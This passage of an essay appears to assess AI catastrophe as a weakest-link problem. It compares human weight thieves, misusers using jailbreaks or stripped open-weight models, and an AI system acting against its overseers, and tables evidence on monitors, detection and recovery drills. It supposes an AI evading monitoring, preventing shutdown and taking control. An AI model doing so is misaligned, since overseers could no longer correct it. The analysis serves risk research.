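Developers get earlier tries with weaker models, so the disagreement is largely about how much they learn from those tries. Yudkowsky compares the problem to the Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due in orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had leaked through a valve and built up over eleven months in space. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with other probes, but ground tests couldn't fully reproduce those conditions. Nobody can safely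 test a system powerful enough to kill everyone, so Yudkowsky expects AI tests to differ even more from real use.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, some commenters accepted that there will be critical tries but argued that work on weaker systems could change the odds substantially. Others replied that the issue is whether developers would learn enough. Both can be right, because early work can greatly reduce the risk and still leave it unacceptably high. Suppose a plan for controlling a superintelligent system has ten hidden flaws, each with an independent 20% chance of causing disaster. If developers fix none of them, the plan has an 89% chance of failing. If weaker systems reveal eight of the flaws and developers fix those, the chance falls to 36%.

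Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protections and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. These measures are useful under almost any view of AI. But they acknowledge that some of their other proposals, such as releasing more open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

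*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also argues that people might recover from losing control to AI, but only if systems at every relevant level can absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. That makes recovery a weakest-link problem too. For example, a society with good backups but no working communications may be unable to use the backups.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they jointly state that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Both camps want developers to treat all AI systems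 as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. If developers managed that, a single breach would not be enough to cause one.

### Three attackers compared

The five premises apply differently to a human intruder who wants to steal model weights, a user who wants dangerous help from a model, and an AI system acting against its overseers.

| Premise | Human intruder | Misuser | AI system |
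|---|---|---|---|
| One breach is enough | One route gives access to the weights, but theft alone is not a catastrophe | One jailbreak may give the answer, but serious attacks usually need more steps | Probably not, unless it already controls something irreversible |
| Attacker finds the weak point | Often, with time and money | Often, because testing a public model is cheap and people share jailbreaks | It may know its surroundings well, but a failed attempt can expose it |
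| Capability overtakes the defence | Depends on who has the better models and staff | Already true of many safeguards, given enough time | True in some tests; uncertain for well-monitored systems |
| Nobody catches it in time | Possible, since copying files can be quick | Likely with downloaded models, less so with monitored accounts | True of several breaches in 2026, none of them catastrophic |
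| Nobody can undo the harm | The developer can't recover copied weights | Depends on whether the attack costs money or lives | True if it can prevent shutdown or spread beyond recall |

The human intruder fits the weakest-link model best, but stolen weights lead to catastrophe only if the thief or a buyer then uses them for something terrible. That person is a misuser with no safeguards to defeat. Semafor's *Anthropic says its AI model hacked three companies* points out that misusers can already remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which are nearly as capable as the leading products. For misusers, the argument depends mainly on the defences outside the model.

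The case for permanent failure is strongest for the AI system, because once it had taken control it could prevent later attempts to correct it. But the claim that a single breach would let it take control has the least direct evidence. None of the three attackers clearly satisfies all five premises today. The misuser comes close to satisfying the premises about finding and overtaking a weak point. How well the AI system satisfies the premises could change most quickly, as developers give it more authority.

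### Evidence for and against each premise

Some of the disagreement is about systems that don't exist yet. Even so, each premise makes some observations more likely than others.

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One breach is enough | One failed safeguard leads to severe harm although all the others work | Realistic exercises keep requiring several separate failures before severe harm occurs |
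| Attacker finds the weak point | Agents quickly choose the least defended route in networks with many decoys | Agents spend most of their attempts on strong defences or set off alarms at decoys |
| Capability overtakes the defence | New models defeat systems that equally capable models have repaired and are defending | Attackers' success rates stay level or fall when both sides receive new models |
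| Nobody catches it in time | Audits keep finding serious breaches that monitors missed | Monitors stop planted attacks early, even when the attacking model knows about the monitoring |
| Nobody can undo the harm | Teams in recovery drills can't regain control once an attacker has reached their repair tools | Teams regain control repeatedly, even after losing their main repair tools |

Anthropic's audit already provides some evidence for the premise about detection, although the harm was modest. Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion counts against the premise.

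Passing recovery drills would show that a team can recover from failures that the drills' organisers thought of and could safely stage. However many drills it passed, they would be weaker evidence that it could recover from an attacker that disabled recovery in a way that no drill had included.
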